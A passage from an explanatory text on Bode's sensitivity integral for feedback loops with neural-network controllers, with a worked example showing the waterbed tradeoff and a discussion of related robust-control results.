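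The proof also needs ln S to be analytic, meaning smooth as a function of a complex variable, throughout the right half-plane. Stability and causality provide this in a feedback loop, which can respond to a disturbance only after it arrives. Images have no time order, so the causality argument does not apply to them.

Bode's theorem can apply when a network is the controller, for example when it reads an aircraft's sensors and moves the control surfaces. Near a steady operating point, a smooth network behaves almost like a linear function, so the theorem applies to small disturbances if the loop is stable and meets the other conditions. The proof does not depend on how the controller was found, so training cannot lower the total.

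Suppose that a deviation from balance doubles at every time step without control, and that a network observes it and applies a correction. For small deviations, only the network's slope k at the balance point matters. The loop is stable if k is between 1 and 3. For loops that work in time steps, Bode's theorem states that the average of ln|S| over all frequencies is the logarithm of the unstable growth factor, here ln 2:

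| Slope k of the network | \|S\| for a constant disturbance | \|S\| for one that reverses at every step | Average of ln\|S\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.69 |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.69 |
| 2.5 | 0.67 | 6.00 | 0.69 |

This is a genuine waterbed effect in a system that contains a neural network. Training that makes the loop better at resisting steady disturbances makes it worse at resisting rapid ones. The conserved total comes from the plant and the feedback, and a linear controller with the same slope would have the same total.

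The equality does not hold for large disturbances, because the network's slope changes as the deviation grows. Information-theoretic results, such as Martins and Dahleh's bound on differential entropy, require causality but not linearity, so they can apply to a neural controller. However, they provide only bounds, not equalities.

Adversarial training has a counterpart in control too. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (Lee, Zhang, Hassani and Matni, 2022) studies linear systems whose disturbances have a random part and a worst-case part. The controller must keep the average of squared deviations and control effort low. Optimising for the worst-case part makes it more robust but worse under purely random disturbances. The paper derives bounds on this loss of performance that depend on properties of the controlled system, such as how easily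 inputs can steer it. Bode's integral also depends on the system being controlled. But the paper's bounds concern average performance under linear controllers and do not identify a total that stays constant.
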